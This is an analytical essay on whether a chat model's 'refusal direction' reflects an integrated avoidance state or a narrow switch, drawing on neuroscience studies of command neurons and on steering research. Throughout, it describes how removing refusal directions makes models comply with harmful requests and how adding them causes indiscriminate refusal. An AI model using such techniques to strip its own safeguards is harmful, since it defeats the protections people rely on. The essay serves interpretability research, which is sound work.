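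The second comparison may be hard to carry out. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of the side effects of steering, leaves out this kind of steering because it is known to make models refuse every prompt. Such indiscriminate refusal doesn't favour either reading, since a stuck switch would cause it and a state like an animal's panic might too.

### From one variable to one state

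The case for an integrated avoidance state often starts from the word "single". Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Harmful requests of very different kinds lead a model to refuse.
2. In each model, one variable controls these refusals. Lowering it stops them, and raising it produces refusals even of harmless requests.
3. If one variable controls the response to many different causes, then those causes put the model into a common state.
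4. A state that makes a model turn away from requests is a state of avoidance.
5. Therefore the model has a unified state of avoidance.

The first premise is true, and the experiment supports the second, except in the Llama 2 models that had a system prompt. But the method can't show that there is only "one variable", because subtracting one average from another always gives exactly one direction, however many there are to find. The experiment shows that one direction is enough to control most refusals. Other directions might have worked as well, and Joad and colleagues, among others, later found several.

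The argument fails at the third premise, as an example of two banks shows. At one, a committee spends a week on each loan application, telephoning employers and debating the housing market. At the other, a program rejects everyone under 21. Both banks record the decision as a single database entry, "approve" or "decline", and another program reads the entry and sends the letter. Overwriting the entry changes the letter equally reliably at either bank, so the fact that this works is no evidence of whether a bank has a committee.

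Refusing is also close to a yes-or-no matter. Whether the model makes a rich evaluation or follows a simple rule, the process has to end in something that inclines the reply toward or away from refusal, and one dimension is enough for that. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeats a mathematical argument that if a model's activations track the odds that a concept applies rather than its opposite, then all the directions that make the concept more probable are parallel. We should then expect one direction for any property that is either present or absent, whether the property is fear or the past tense. However, the argument depends on that assumption about activations, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows exactly why steering works.

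Still, the result was not guaranteed. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) lists truthfulness and sentiment alongside refusal as properties researchers have treated as single directions, but notes that the effects of steering vary greatly between behaviours and that steering is sometimes counterproductive. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failure to find a usable direction for giving in when a user pushes back, although that is also a choice between two kinds of reply. So the refusal experiment showed that, in these models, many routes to refusal share a stage where one simple quantity has a large influence. A model could instead have had separate mechanisms for malware, fraud and violence, with nothing in common until the first words of the reply.

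That rules out one way the integrated reading could be false, which is that each kind of harmful request has its own independent route to refusal, with no common state for them to trigger. An integrated state roughly requires a common quantity, but a narrow switch also has one.

Looking at what influences the quantity can help distinguish the committee from the age rule. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a way to do this: find which changes earlier in the model would alter the refusal direction most, look for interpretable features that correspond to those changes, and then steer with these features to test whether they affect refusal. If the features turned out to concern intentions, victims and consequences, the model would have something like the committee, but if they responded only to a few alarming words, it would have something more like the age rule.

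Even the committee would not be enough to establish the conclusion, because a careful evaluation can produce only a letter. The fourth premise obscures this gap because it uses "avoidance" for any turning away. An avoidance state would have more than one way to achieve its end, unlike the letter-writing program at either bank.

### From intact abilities to a narrow switch

The opposite argument starts from what removing the direction left alone:

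1. Removing the direction stops a model refusing harmful requests.
2. Removing it leaves the model's other abilities intact.
3. Removing an integrated avoidance state would disturb much else in the model.
4. Therefore the direction carries no such state, and only switches refusal on and off.

This seems to have the better evidence, since MMLU and GSM8K cover a wide range of knowledge and reasoning. But the second premise is partly a result of how the researchers chose their direction. They computed the difference of averages at different points in a model, which gave them many candidates. They preferred candidates whose removal did most to prevent refusals, and rejected any whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless requests.

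Choosing a direction with few side effects made sense for researchers who wanted a clean intervention. But a candidate tied to a broader state that was somewhat active in ordinary conversation would probably have been rejected. The lack of side effects therefore can't be cited as a finding about refusal, because the direction was selected for it.

The researchers' scoring method may also have favoured narrow directions. Generating and reading full replies for every candidate would have taken a long time, so they scored each one by the probability that a reply would begin with a word typical of that model's refusals. A direction that strongly influences how replies begin scores well, whatever else it does or fails to do.

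The selection also limited how narrow the direction could be. The researchers excluded candidates so close to the model's output that removing them might only have blocked particular words, which helps to explain why the altered models could still write refusing phrases on request. The check on harmless requests measured only how much the model's predictions changed on everyday instructions, so a direction could have passed it and still damaged performance in areas such as mathematics or law. The selection therefore built in some of the narrowness, but the intact scores on MMLU and GSM8K are still a finding.

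These scores measure the wrong abilities, however. An avoidance state occurs in the presence of a threat, and school mathematics contains none. A person who took a drug that abolished fear could still do long division. In the models, most harmless requests lie close to zero along the refusal direction, so removing the direction barely alters their activations, just as it left the harmless rows of the table unchanged. The scores on such questions could therefore change little, whatever the direction does when a request is harmful. The third premise is false as it stands, because removing an integrated avoidance state should disturb the model's other ways of avoiding harm, and MMLU doesn't measure those.

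Wider tests have found side effects in areas where one would more expect them. Siu and colleagues used several methods to suppress refusal in three small chat models and measured eight other behaviours. Reasoning was preserved, in agreement with the 2024 results, but moral judgement was often impaired. On a set of short ethical dilemmas, the models' performance fell by as much as 26%. These effects appeared even though the researchers' standard setting used the same kind of filter against changes on harmless requests, which favours small side effects.

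Choosing the morally correct answer to a dilemma isn't refusing, so a direction that only controlled refusal shouldn't affect it. The drop is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the narrow reading, but it is less clear what it supports. The direction could partly represent harm, so that weakening this representation makes the model worse at spotting wrongdoing. The drop could also reflect an avoidance state, if wrong actions seem more acceptable once the model loses its tendency to avoid them.

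The 26% drop is also the largest among the combinations of model and method, and Siu and colleagues describe the pattern without claiming to know its cause. They didn't test whether models would leave a conversation or how they would choose between tasks, so a model could have lost some of its moral judgement and kept every other way of avoiding harm. A fairer test of the third premise would use directions not selected for their small side effects, and would measure what the model does about harm when it can't refuse.

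## Animal experiments with the same design

Neuroscientists were starting and stopping animals' behaviour at single sites in the nervous system long before chat models existed. They call a neuron that can do this a command neuron, a name that goes back to Kazuo Ikeda. *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity* recounts that Ikeda stimulated a crayfish's neurons one at a time and eventually found some that turned on or off the nerve rhythm that makes its swimmerets, the small limbs under its abdomen, beat.

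Biologists later used the term "command neuron" for almost any neuron that produced a behaviour when stimulated. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, objected that this ignored what the neuron does in ordinary life. They proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, and described how to test this. Researchers first record the neuron while the animal responds to a stimulus. They then remove the neuron and check that the stimulus no longer produces the response. Finally, they fire the neuron in its normal pattern and check that the complete behaviour follows.

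The refusal experiment followed nearly the same plan as the animal experiments. The shift that the researchers added came close to the "normal pattern", because it was about as large as the natural gap between harmful and harmless requests. The evidence for necessity was weaker, because Llama 2 models with their standard system prompt often kept refusing after the researchers removed the direction.

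In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990), Kupfermann and Weiss recalled working on a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that had very extensive connections and seemed an ideal candidate for a command neuron. Stimulating it never produced behaviour and only altered activity already under way.

Their definition concerns one behaviour at a time. A neuron that meets it starts that behaviour, but may or may not start others or act through a state like fear.

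### A single trigger for a reflex

A startled fish bends into a C shape and kicks away. *The archerfish predictive C-start* explains how two giant neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side, usually start this movement. One cell fires a single electrical impulse, which crosses to the other side of the body and runs down the spinal cord. The trunk muscles on that side contract almost simultaneously and bend the fish.

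This is avoidance in the ordinary sense, since it takes the fish away from danger. But it is a reflex, a single fast movement triggered when the cell fires once. The fish may also be afraid, but the fact that firing this cell makes it flee isn't evidence of that.

Fish can still escape without their Mauthner cells. Researchers who destroyed the cells have repeatedly found that at least some escapes were just as quick and powerful as before. *C Starts with Mauthner Cells and Without* summarises work by Kohashi and Oda, who showed that other, similar cells can trigger the turn, especially when something touches the fish's head. These escapes began slightly later than normal ones, but the researchers couldn't tell the two apart once they had begun.

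In *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush*, researchers destroyed both Mauthner cells in four goldfish and then crushed the top of the spinal cord. The fish showed startle responses again 61 to 253 days after the operation.

The similar cells may be a poorer substitute for the Mauthner cells in some conditions. *High Behavioral Variability Mediated by Altered Neuronal Excitability in auts2 Mutant Zebrafish* examines fish with a mutation that makes their Mauthner cells fire unreliably. It proposes that these fish escape much later when only the similar cells fire, and not at all when neither type fires. Normal zebrafish larvae also have a second kind of escape, which *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* describes as slower, weaker and more variable. Faint sounds are more likely to produce this kind.

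So the Mauthner cell is not strictly necessary for escape. But having a backup doesn't make a reflex a state, because several triggers can lead to the same movement. Likewise, a second route to refusal in a chat model would show that refusal has a backup, but not that anything coordinates refusing with other ways of avoiding harm.

### Telling a state from a relay

In *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015) asked whether a type of neuron in the mouse hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, helped to produce an emotional state or only relayed signals. This question is much like the one about refusal. Textbooks described the hypothalamus as a relay that passes the output of the amygdala, an emotional centre, to the structures that make an animal freeze or run.

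The researchers needed criteria that didn't depend on knowing what a mouse feels. The study's senior author, David Anderson, had proposed some with Ralph Adolphs in 2014. According to *Animal emotion*, the two defined an emotion broadly, as a state of the central nervous system that produces bodily, behavioural and cognitive responses. They put "subjective" responses in brackets because they didn't expect every animal to have them.

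Anderson and Adolphs listed four features that such states share across emotions and species. *Scalability* means a stronger state produces more of a behaviour, or a different behaviour. *Valence* means the state is positive or negative, as shown by whether the animal approaches or avoids its cause. *Generalisation* means many stimuli can cause the state, and it can control many responses. *Persistence* means the state outlasts its cause.

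This framework resembles Frijda's theory but covers attention and goals in less detail. It depends on the premise that emotional states cause behaviour, which Kunwar and colleagues state openly. If that premise is true, behaviour with these four features is evidence of a state with the same features.

*Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* reports that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux opposes using the word "emotion" outside the human context and writes of "survival circuits" instead. The tests are useful even to someone who agrees with LeDoux, since an integrated avoidance state need not be an emotion. The four features may be fairly easy to find, though. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* argues that flies show all of them, partly because their movements changed more after longer isolation or mechanical shock.

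### What stimulation did to the mice

The neurons carry a genetic marker called SF1, which let the researchers target them without targeting their neighbours. They used a virus to make these neurons sensitive to blue light, then delivered the light through an optical fibre in the brain. Control mice also received the light, but their neurons had only a fluorescent protein and didn't respond to the light.

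Mice given ten seconds of light in their home cage froze within about half a second. After about eight seconds of freezing, roughly half of them began a burst of fast, undirected running, often with vigorous jumping. One cell type could therefore produce quite different defensive actions, whereas the Mauthner cell produces only one.

The action also depended on how strongly the researchers stimulated the neurons. The threshold for the running burst was about five times as high as the threshold for freezing. In a test on two mice with a fibre on each side of the brain, lighting one side produced only freezing, while lighting both could produce running as well. The researchers used these light levels in separate experiments:

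| Light (milliwatts per square millimetre) | Effect on the mice |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | They withdrew from the place where the light came on |
| 0.65 | They froze |
| 1.0 | They broke off mating, fighting or eating |
| 5.25 | They froze and then ran |

The interruptions are the closest thing in these experiments to control precedence. The researchers switched on the light while mice were mating, attacking an intruder or eating, and the mice quickly stopped in all three cases. This alone might show little, because a mouse that freezes also stops eating. But the researchers report, without showing the data, that shorter stimulation could interrupt these activities before any freezing began.

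To test persistence, the researchers watched the mice after the light went off. Mice that had been running then froze for two to eight seconds. Mice that had been freezing moved around the edge of the cage faster than before, and some tried to jump out. The jumping lasted 15 to 20 seconds, and the extra movement faded over 40 to 60 seconds. Mice that had stopped mating took longer to start again than they did after yellow light, which doesn't activate the neurons.

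Rebound, in which a mouse moves more simply because it had been holding still, could explain some of this, but it explains other results less well. In a box with two chambers, mice that had escaped the side where they were stimulated avoided the middle of the safe side, a standard sign of anxiety in rodents. Stimulation also nearly doubled the level of a stress hormone in their blood.

The box mainly tested valence. Its two sides were identical, and for 20 minutes an observer switched on a light whenever the mouse entered one particular side. The light was too weak to cause much freezing or running. The mice still spent less time on that side than control mice did, and left it sooner and faster. But they didn't become slower to re-enter it, so they didn't seem to have learned that the place was bad.

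Stronger stimulation did produce learning. The researchers gave the two chambers different smells, floors and walls, and stimulated each mouse in the one it preferred. Before training, the mice spent about 75% of their time in the preferred chamber. They avoided it for ten minutes after training, even though the light was off, and about 38% of that change remained a day later.

This experiment mattered because earlier researchers had failed to produce learned defence by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, and some had concluded that it was not an emotional centre. The result also makes it less likely that the mice ran only because their movement was triggered directly. In that case, they would have had no obvious reason to stay away the next day, unless they disliked being made to run.

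A similar test is possible in a chat model. Researchers could add the refusal direction whenever a model chose one of two harmless tasks and see whether it began to choose the other. Indiscriminate refusal would be a problem, since a model that refuses both tasks hasn't chosen between them. The mouse experiment avoided this problem by using light too weak to cause much freezing. (Researchers have also given models choice tests to look for emotion-like states.)

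### What the mice lost and kept

In other mice, the researchers used a virus to kill over 90% of the SF1 neurons, and counts showed that two neighbouring groups of neurons were unaffected. When they put a rat in a mesh cage beside these mice, the mice spent far more time near it than normal mice did. Some hung on to the mesh and tried to poke their noses through.

Losing the neurons also changed how mice behaved when no predator was present. Mice without them were slower to learn to freeze at a tone that came before a foot shock, though they eventually froze as much as other mice. They also showed less anxiety in three standard tests, including one that measures how long a mouse stays in the lit half of a box. They moved at normal speed in these tests, so the results weren't just due to greater activity.

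But when a dark shape grew overhead like an approaching bird, they fled or froze as normal mice do. Kunwar and colleagues suggest that other circuits may also handle this threat, or that it may have its own specialised pathway. Other kinds of defence seem to depend on other sites. *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus* cites studies in which defence against other mice depended on a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus. In *Defensive Behaviors Driven by a Hypothalamic-Ventral Midbrain Circuit*, stimulating a third part caused escape jumping, hiding and learned aversion.

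A state can therefore coordinate many defensive responses without coordinating all of them. If a chat model without its refusal direction still declined one kind of harmful task, that wouldn't refute the integrated reading, just as the response to the shadow doesn't refute the claim about mice. The integrated reading would be doubtful if removing the direction eliminated only refusal.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

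Kunwar and colleagues describe the SF1 neurons as "sufficient" to drive defensive actions and "required" for defence in various contexts. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) criticise this vocabulary in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*. They argue that biologists have carelessly borrowed the phrase from formal logic and that the resulting fallacy often causes confusion.

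A 2018 *Nature* editorial, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience*, illustrated the argument with the gene *eyeless*. Biologists often call this gene necessary and sufficient for a fruit fly to develop a retina. A fly can't develop a retina without it, but the gene isn't enough on its own, because a retina needs other genes too. The phrase can also be too strict. The Yoshiharas complain that it has kept the Mauthner cell from counting as a command neuron, and they prefer "indispensable and inducing".

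Anderson and the geneticist Paul Sternberg replied in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (2019). They argue that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes something and one that adds it, and don't mean it as a definition. That seems a fair defence of the wording. But, more importantly, they concede that when researchers manipulate a whole population of neurons, one subset might be responsible for the effect of stimulation and another for the effect of removal.

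Researchers also separate permissive causes from instructive ones. Petrol is permissive, because a car needs it to move but a full tank doesn't make the car go faster. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder does. Removing either stops the car, so researchers have to add more of a cause to tell which kind it is. In the refusal experiment, adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, which suggests that the direction is instructive, though an instructive cause can still control only one thing.

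In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, Grace Lindsay objects that activating a brain structure makes a mouse cry only if much else is in place, including its lungs and the right state in the circuits further along. A slightly different experiment could therefore give a different result. In the refusal experiment, the Llama 2 system prompt changed the result.

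Stimulating the cells starts a defensive action in both the fish and the mouse, and both animals can keep some of their defences after researchers destroy them. These results don't distinguish a reflex from a state. The evidence for a state in the mouse is the range of actions, the interruptions, the after-effects and the learning. A single trigger for refusal is likewise compatible with both an integrated avoidance state and a narrow output switch.

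*Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes emotional systems as having a "fan-in", through which varied stimuli lead to a common state, and a "fan-out", through which that state produces many coordinated responses. The refusal experiment gave good evidence of fan-in but measured very little of the fan-out.

### Cell types and directions

SF1 neurons are a physical cell type that exists in the animal whether or not anyone studies it. They have a genetic marker, and anatomists can trace their fibres to other regions. A refusal direction, by contrast, is computed from two sets of requests that an analyst chooses. Different requests could give a somewhat different direction, and nothing in the model marks one of them as the real one.

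This makes a broad effect harder to interpret in a chat model, because the computed direction may mix refusal with the recognition of harm. The mouse study has a milder version of this problem. Kunwar and colleagues acknowledge that the SF1 neurons may include subgroups with different thresholds, so freezing and running might have separate triggers that lie side by side. They cite another study in which stimulating the neurons' fibres caused immobility or escape, depending on which region the fibres led to. However, individual neurons sent branches to both regions, which is physical evidence that the same cells can influence both actions. Researchers can't get this kind of evidence for a direction in a model, because it has no branches to trace.

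In other ways, models are easier to study. Anderson and Sternberg warn that an animal may take days or weeks to recover after researchers destroy brain tissue, which gives other circuits time to compensate. In a model, researchers can remove a direction for a single reply, restore it, and run the same conversation again. They can also compute the direction from several unrelated sets of requests. If refusal, bailing and task choice changed together every time, an accidental mixture would be a less likely explanation.

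## How many directions control refusal

The 2024 experiment used a method that could find only one refusal direction in each model. Later researchers used other methods and studied other kinds of refusal, and they found many directions that make a model refuse more or less often. The number of directions can't prove or rule out a unified avoidance state, but the newer experiments also show how much the directions have in common.

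### Directions found by search

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions without averaging. They started with a random direction and adjusted it in small steps until it met two requirements. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They did this for seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

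The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones and had fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the averaged direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods, by 8.3 points, while removing the optimised one lowered it by 4.4. So part of the drop came from the choice of direction rather than the loss of refusal. But some of the drop remained in all seven models, even though the search penalised changes to answers to harmless requests.

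Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several directions at once, all at right angles to each other, such that any mixture of them would also control refusal. The mixtures form a cone. If b₁ to bₙ are the directions, the cone contains every

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. On graph paper, with b₁ pointing right and b₂ pointing up, the cone is the upper right quarter of the page. It leaves out negative amounts because they would weaken refusal and work against the other directions.

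Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions. To check a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and removed each in turn. As the cones grew, removing the weakest of these directions stopped fewer refusals. The decline was marked at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, so that model may support only about four. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B, against 1,536 in the smallest version). Causing refusals was easier than stopping them, and nearly all the directions in even the largest Qwen cones could cause them.

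### Right angles and independence

Several directions can meet both requirements even if the model's decision depends on only one quantity. In the earlier toy example, r̂ is (0.8, 0.6), the harmful requests lie 5 along it, and the harmless ones lie at 0. Suppose the toy model refuses exactly those requests that lie more than 2.5 along r̂. Adding 5 in the vertical direction, (0, 1), moves a harmless request 3 along r̂, so the model refuses it. Removing the vertical part of the harmful requests leaves the English one at (1, 0) and the French one at (−2, 0). These lie 0.8 and −1.6 along r̂, so the model answers both.

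The vertical direction controls refusal here only because it overlaps with r̂. Every direction between the two would also control refusal, so even this simple model has a cone of refusal directions.

Researchers measure such overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For r̂ and the vertical direction it is 0.6. Removing one refusal direction, v, can affect another, r, even when the two are at right angles. The removal doesn't change the amount along r at the point in the model where it happens, but later layers compute their results from the altered activation, and those results can differ along r.

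Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the averaged one. Removing either direction reduced activity along the other in later layers, so directions at right angles can still affect each other.

They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

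where x is the normal activation, x₋μ is the activation when the researchers have removed μ throughout the model, and x₋λ is the same for λ. In words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other.

They still found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction removed stopped more refusals. Removing several averaged directions from different layers did not have this effect. A prompt could also lower activity along one of the independent directions, so the model's own processing can change activity along these directions.

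The paper concludes that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This is a reasonable interpretation of the results from removing directions in combination, which would be hard to explain if the directions all represented the same quantity. But directions can be independent of each other and still act on the same later stage. The search also trained every direction to produce the same target replies, and the researchers generated the refusals among these by steering with the averaged direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

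### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared refusals made for different reasons. They sorted requests from four public datasets into 11 categories. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Two concern what the model is or can do, such as questions that treat it as a person or requests to transcribe a recording. Two contain requests too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and the last comes from a test of over-refusal. For each category, they computed an averaged direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

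In Gemma, the refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were the closest, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost at right angles to each other. Directions computed from different requests in the same category had an average similarity above 0.95, so the differences between categories are not noise. The categories fell into two groups, with safety and policy in one and inability and missing information in the other.

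Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so a similarity of 0.5 means the categories share a good deal. Some of this similarity comes from the method. Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the average of activations from the same pool of harmless requests, which gives them a common part regardless of what the refusals are like.

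To test whether the categories differed only in topic, Joad and colleagues rewrote the requests used to find a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different reason for refusal. They then steered Gemma with the new direction. The reasons shifted as intended in four of six cases. The largest shift came from rewriting safety requests as requests for things a model cannot do, which raised refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. When asked about human taxidermy, the unsteered model cited its illegality, while the steered model cited being an AI that could not perform actions in the real world. The other three shifts were small, at four to seven refusals each.

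Strong steering with nearly any of the 11 original directions made the models refuse almost every request, harmful or harmless. In Gemma, refusal rates rose to 92–100% for harmful requests and 93–100% for harmless ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

This near-uniformity is partly due to the strength of the steering, because the directions' effects can't be told apart once a model refuses everything. At one moderate strength, over-refusal in Gemma ranged from 47% with the direction for incomplete requests to 100% with several safety directions. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strengths, though over-refusal increases with refusal in all of them.

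The directions produced different styles of refusal. The researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction from incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand and asked for more context. With a safety direction, it called theft illegal and immoral. Across 25 harmful requests, Gemma cited its own limits every time with the first direction and cited safety every time with the general safety direction. Llama's reasons for refusing depended less on the direction, and it often cited safety whichever one the researchers used.

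An avoidance state should involve treating something as bad. Someone who says "I don't understand, what do you mean?" about a theft isn't obviously avoiding the theft. If steering towards confusion and steering towards moral objection both count as raising "refusal", the fact that both raise it is weak evidence that they produce the same avoidance state.

### What removing the directions did

Removing the directions gave less uniform results than adding them. The figures below show the percentage of refusals that stopped when Joad and colleagues removed a direction and tested the model on requests from all 11 categories.

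| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General safety category | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Most effective single category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of all 11, main results | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Mixture of all 11, average of five runs in the appendix | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |

The categories may have a common component, but simple mixing doesn't find it as reliably as the main results suggest. In those results, directions from single categories transfer poorly and a mixed direction works broadly, which is the evidence for a common component. But the appendix lists the mixed direction's three high figures under other directions. It gives 87.1% for a direction from a single safety dataset, and the other two figures are the best of five runs with a more selective set of requests. The plain mixture did much worse.

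A low transfer figure also can't show whether other refusals have a separate mechanism if the direction fails on the refusals it came from. In Gemma, for example, the general safety direction stopped only 2.5% of refusals even within the safety and policy group.

Elsewhere, the paper reports that removing a safety direction from Gemma eliminated its refusals of requests about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, while 34% to 45% of refusals remained in the four categories about inability and missing information. This seems to contradict the 1.8% in the table. The two results come from different test sets, and the paper doesn't specify how the researchers computed the second safety direction, so they probably used two different directions. This is plausible because, in the appendix, another direction from the same safety dataset stopped 96% of Gemma's safety and policy refusals.

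The most informative comparison in the paper uses that other direction, because it came from safety requests alone. In Qwen, removing it stopped 92% of safety and policy refusals and 76% of refusals about inability or missing information. In Gemma, the figures were 96% and 25%. Qwen therefore seems to refuse both kinds of request largely through the same mechanism, while Gemma seems to do so much less. Llama's figures, 65% and 53%, are harder to interpret because the test used requests that Qwen had refused, and Llama might have answered some of them even without the removal.

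### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues looked for what the categories share with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts. The first half of the network turns an activation x into a long list of amounts, nearly all of them zero. The second half uses the list to rebuild the activation as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction the network has learned, and each z is how much of that direction is present. A request for a threatening letter in French might break down into some "threat", some "letter" and some "French". Researchers call these learned parts features, and guess what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

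The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features at each layer. For each category, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most characteristic of refused requests, compared with harmless ones the model answered. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists, and the researchers call these a reusable core. The remaining features belonged to one or a few categories and seemed to affect the style or subject of a refusal, such as a legal disclaimer.

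The size of this core is less impressive than it sounds. Only a few features are active in any one activation, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused requests from answered ones. Comparing nearly every category with the same harmless requests would also make the lists more alike. A steering test gives better evidence. Steering with the average of only ten top features from a category raised both refusal and over-refusal much as before, while random features had a much weaker effect.

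The meaning of the shared features is unclear. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each feature from the texts that activated it most, and the labels changed with the dataset. GPT-4 linked one feature to commissioning harmful public messages in the combined data, but to unsupported formats among requests that the model couldn't carry out. It linked a second feature to missing attachments in one setting and malware in another.

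If the labels are correct, a feature that responds both to requests for malware and to requests with a missing attachment doesn't represent harm. It could represent the conclusion that the request won't be fulfilled, or the apology that is about to follow. The researchers examined activations immediately before the reply begins, when the model would represent both, and they note that earlier activations might help distinguish the effects of the request from preparation for the reply.

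### Refusing because of an instruction

Some refusals seem to lie outside this common mechanism. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026) examines how many dimensions researchers need to control a behaviour reliably. It defines steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which using more stops improving control. Both adding and removing the directions must work, and the replies must stay coherent.

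One direction was enough to control ordinary refusals of harmful requests in both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Different ways of computing that direction often worked equally well, as one would expect if refusal directions form cones. The study then tested models instructed to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing even five dimensions did not stop these refusals in either model, and it made Qwen's replies incoherent.

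The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the directions for ordinary refusals came from contrasting requests, while those for instructed refusals came from contrasting replies. The second method may be responsible for the failure at five dimensions. But removing the directions for ordinary refusals also did little to stop the instructed ones, and that result doesn't depend on the second method.

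A final switch between refusing and complying should have affected both, and a general state of not complying should have too, because a model that follows an instruction to refuse everything is not complying with the user's question. The result therefore limits the narrow and integrated readings.

An instruction to refuse only *harmful* requests did not give the same protection, and removing one direction still stopped refusals. This may be because the direction carries information about harm. Without that information, a model can't identify which requests the instruction covers, but it can still follow an instruction to refuse everything. However, Arditi and colleagues found that a system prompt about avoiding harm did preserve many refusals in Llama 2, so this pattern may not hold for every model.

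### Different directions, the same connections

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how steering produces or prevents a refusal. They treated the model as a network of connections, in which each part takes as input what earlier parts have added to the residual stream. They estimated how much each connection contributed to steering's effect on the model's choice of words. They then steered the model while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values.

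About 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared an averaged direction with two they had trained by different methods. The three directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 but acted through largely the same connections. The set of connections for one direction also worked for the others, whereas a random set twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

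This helps explain how so many directions can control refusal, because they influence the same later machinery from different starting points. It doesn't show that the machinery is a state of avoidance. Cheng and colleagues scored connections by their effect on the next word, so their method would identify a common route to producing refusals whether or not that route was part of a broader avoidance state.

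Their results on attention bear more directly on the integrated reading. When the researchers prevented steering from changing how much the models drew on each earlier token, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across the three models. Steering with the refusal direction works mainly by changing what the models take from earlier tokens, and depends little on changing which tokens they draw on.

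The models could therefore refuse without the shift in attention that Goldenberg and Gross expect from fear. Steering might still have shifted the models' attention in ways that affected something other than refusal, but the experiment did not measure this.

Attention may not be essential to the refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, examined Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention as other chat models do. They gave the same requests to Falcon-Mamba and to ordinary models, and looked for a rotation that would line up one model's activations with the other's. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, so it has little freedom to create a match that isn't there.

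Removing a refusal direction carried over from an ordinary model stopped about as many of Falcon-Mamba's refusals as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction did. Removing a random direction had a far smaller effect. As a further control, the rotation used to carry directions between models was fitted to activations from mismatched requests, and a detector of harmful requests carried over with that rotation did worse than guessing. The correspondence was weaker in RWKV-6, a third kind of model.

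The direction is probably not a by-product of one model design. Similar training could explain why different models have it, since they all learn from large amounts of human text and most developers teach them to refuse similar requests. Any system trained to reject certain inputs must distinguish them from the rest, whether or not it has a state like fear.

### What a count can show

The number of dimensions doesn't measure how unified a state is. An integrated avoidance state could occupy many dimensions, just as describing a single storm takes wind speed, air pressure, humidity and other variables that change together. A narrow output switch could also have several independent inputs, much as a stairwell lamp may have a separate switch on every floor that only controls the lamp.

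Counting directions would be more informative if different directions controlled different behaviours. Experiments so far have measured refusal, the wording of refusals, and performance on unrelated tasks, but not whether each direction also affects other ways of avoiding harm, such as leaving a conversation.

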